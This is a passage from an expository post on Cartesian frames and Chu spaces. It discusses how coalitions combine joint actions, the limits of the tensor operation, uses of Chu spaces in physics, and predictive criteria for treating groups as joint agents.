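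Two coalitions can combine their joint actions whenever those actions assign the same choice to each shared member. For example, a plan for Jack and Kate can be combined with a plan for Kate and Luke if both give Kate the same vote. Each pair has four plans, which makes 16 possible combinations. Eight of these give Kate the same vote in both plans, and they correspond to the eight ways the three can vote. The tensor of the two pairs, by contrast, is ⊤.

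In this literature, an alpha power is a set of outcomes that a coalition can ensure, so it corresponds to what Garrabrant calls ensuring. The paper doesn't make the usual assumption that agents are independent, so two people may each have an action available but be unable to act together. For example, if Jack and Kate arrive at the polling station and find one ballot paper left, either can vote, but not both.

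Tensor cannot directly express this, since its rows are all the pairs in A × B, and a sub-tensor deletes columns but never rows. The usual fix is to redescribe the options as attempts. Jack and Kate can both *try* to take the ballot paper, and the worlds must then include what happens when they do. This is reasonable, but it gives the modeller one more thing to specify before using the algebra.

### Chu spaces in physics, and which agents to recognize

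Chu spaces have also continued to appear in physics. In *The logic of quantum mechanics* (2025), the rows are states of a physical system rather than options, and the columns are effects, which represent possible measurement results. The morphisms satisfy the same matching condition as morphisms between frames. *Communication protocols and QECCs from the perspective of TQFT, Part I* (2023), which deals with quantum communication and error correction, applies the formulas for sum and tensor to Barwise and Seligman's tables of tokens and types, and keeps Pratt's interpretations of both operations.

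*A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) uses the general construction, including a standard way to turn any object into a Chu space by pairing it with all its arrows to the dualizing object. For tables, this turns a bare list of options into a frame with the same columns as !C. An agent's power comes from the columns that its environment lacks, so with two or more worlds the resulting agent is always powerless.

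*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) bears more directly on joint agents. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the "reference frame" used to describe it. These frames are not Garrabrant's tables, and the paper does not define them mathematically. It also leaves open which frames are defensible. One possible principle is to select frames by how well they predict or explain, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to understand certain systems as agents.

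Garrabrant's membership test has no such principle, so it accepts a baker in Lisbon and a bus driver in Osaka as a joint agent. A predictive standard could distinguish this pair from Jack and Kate. If Jack and Kate always settle on a common vote over breakfast, an observer will predict their votes better by treating them as one agent than by treating them separately. Treating the baker and the driver as one agent would not improve predictions about either.
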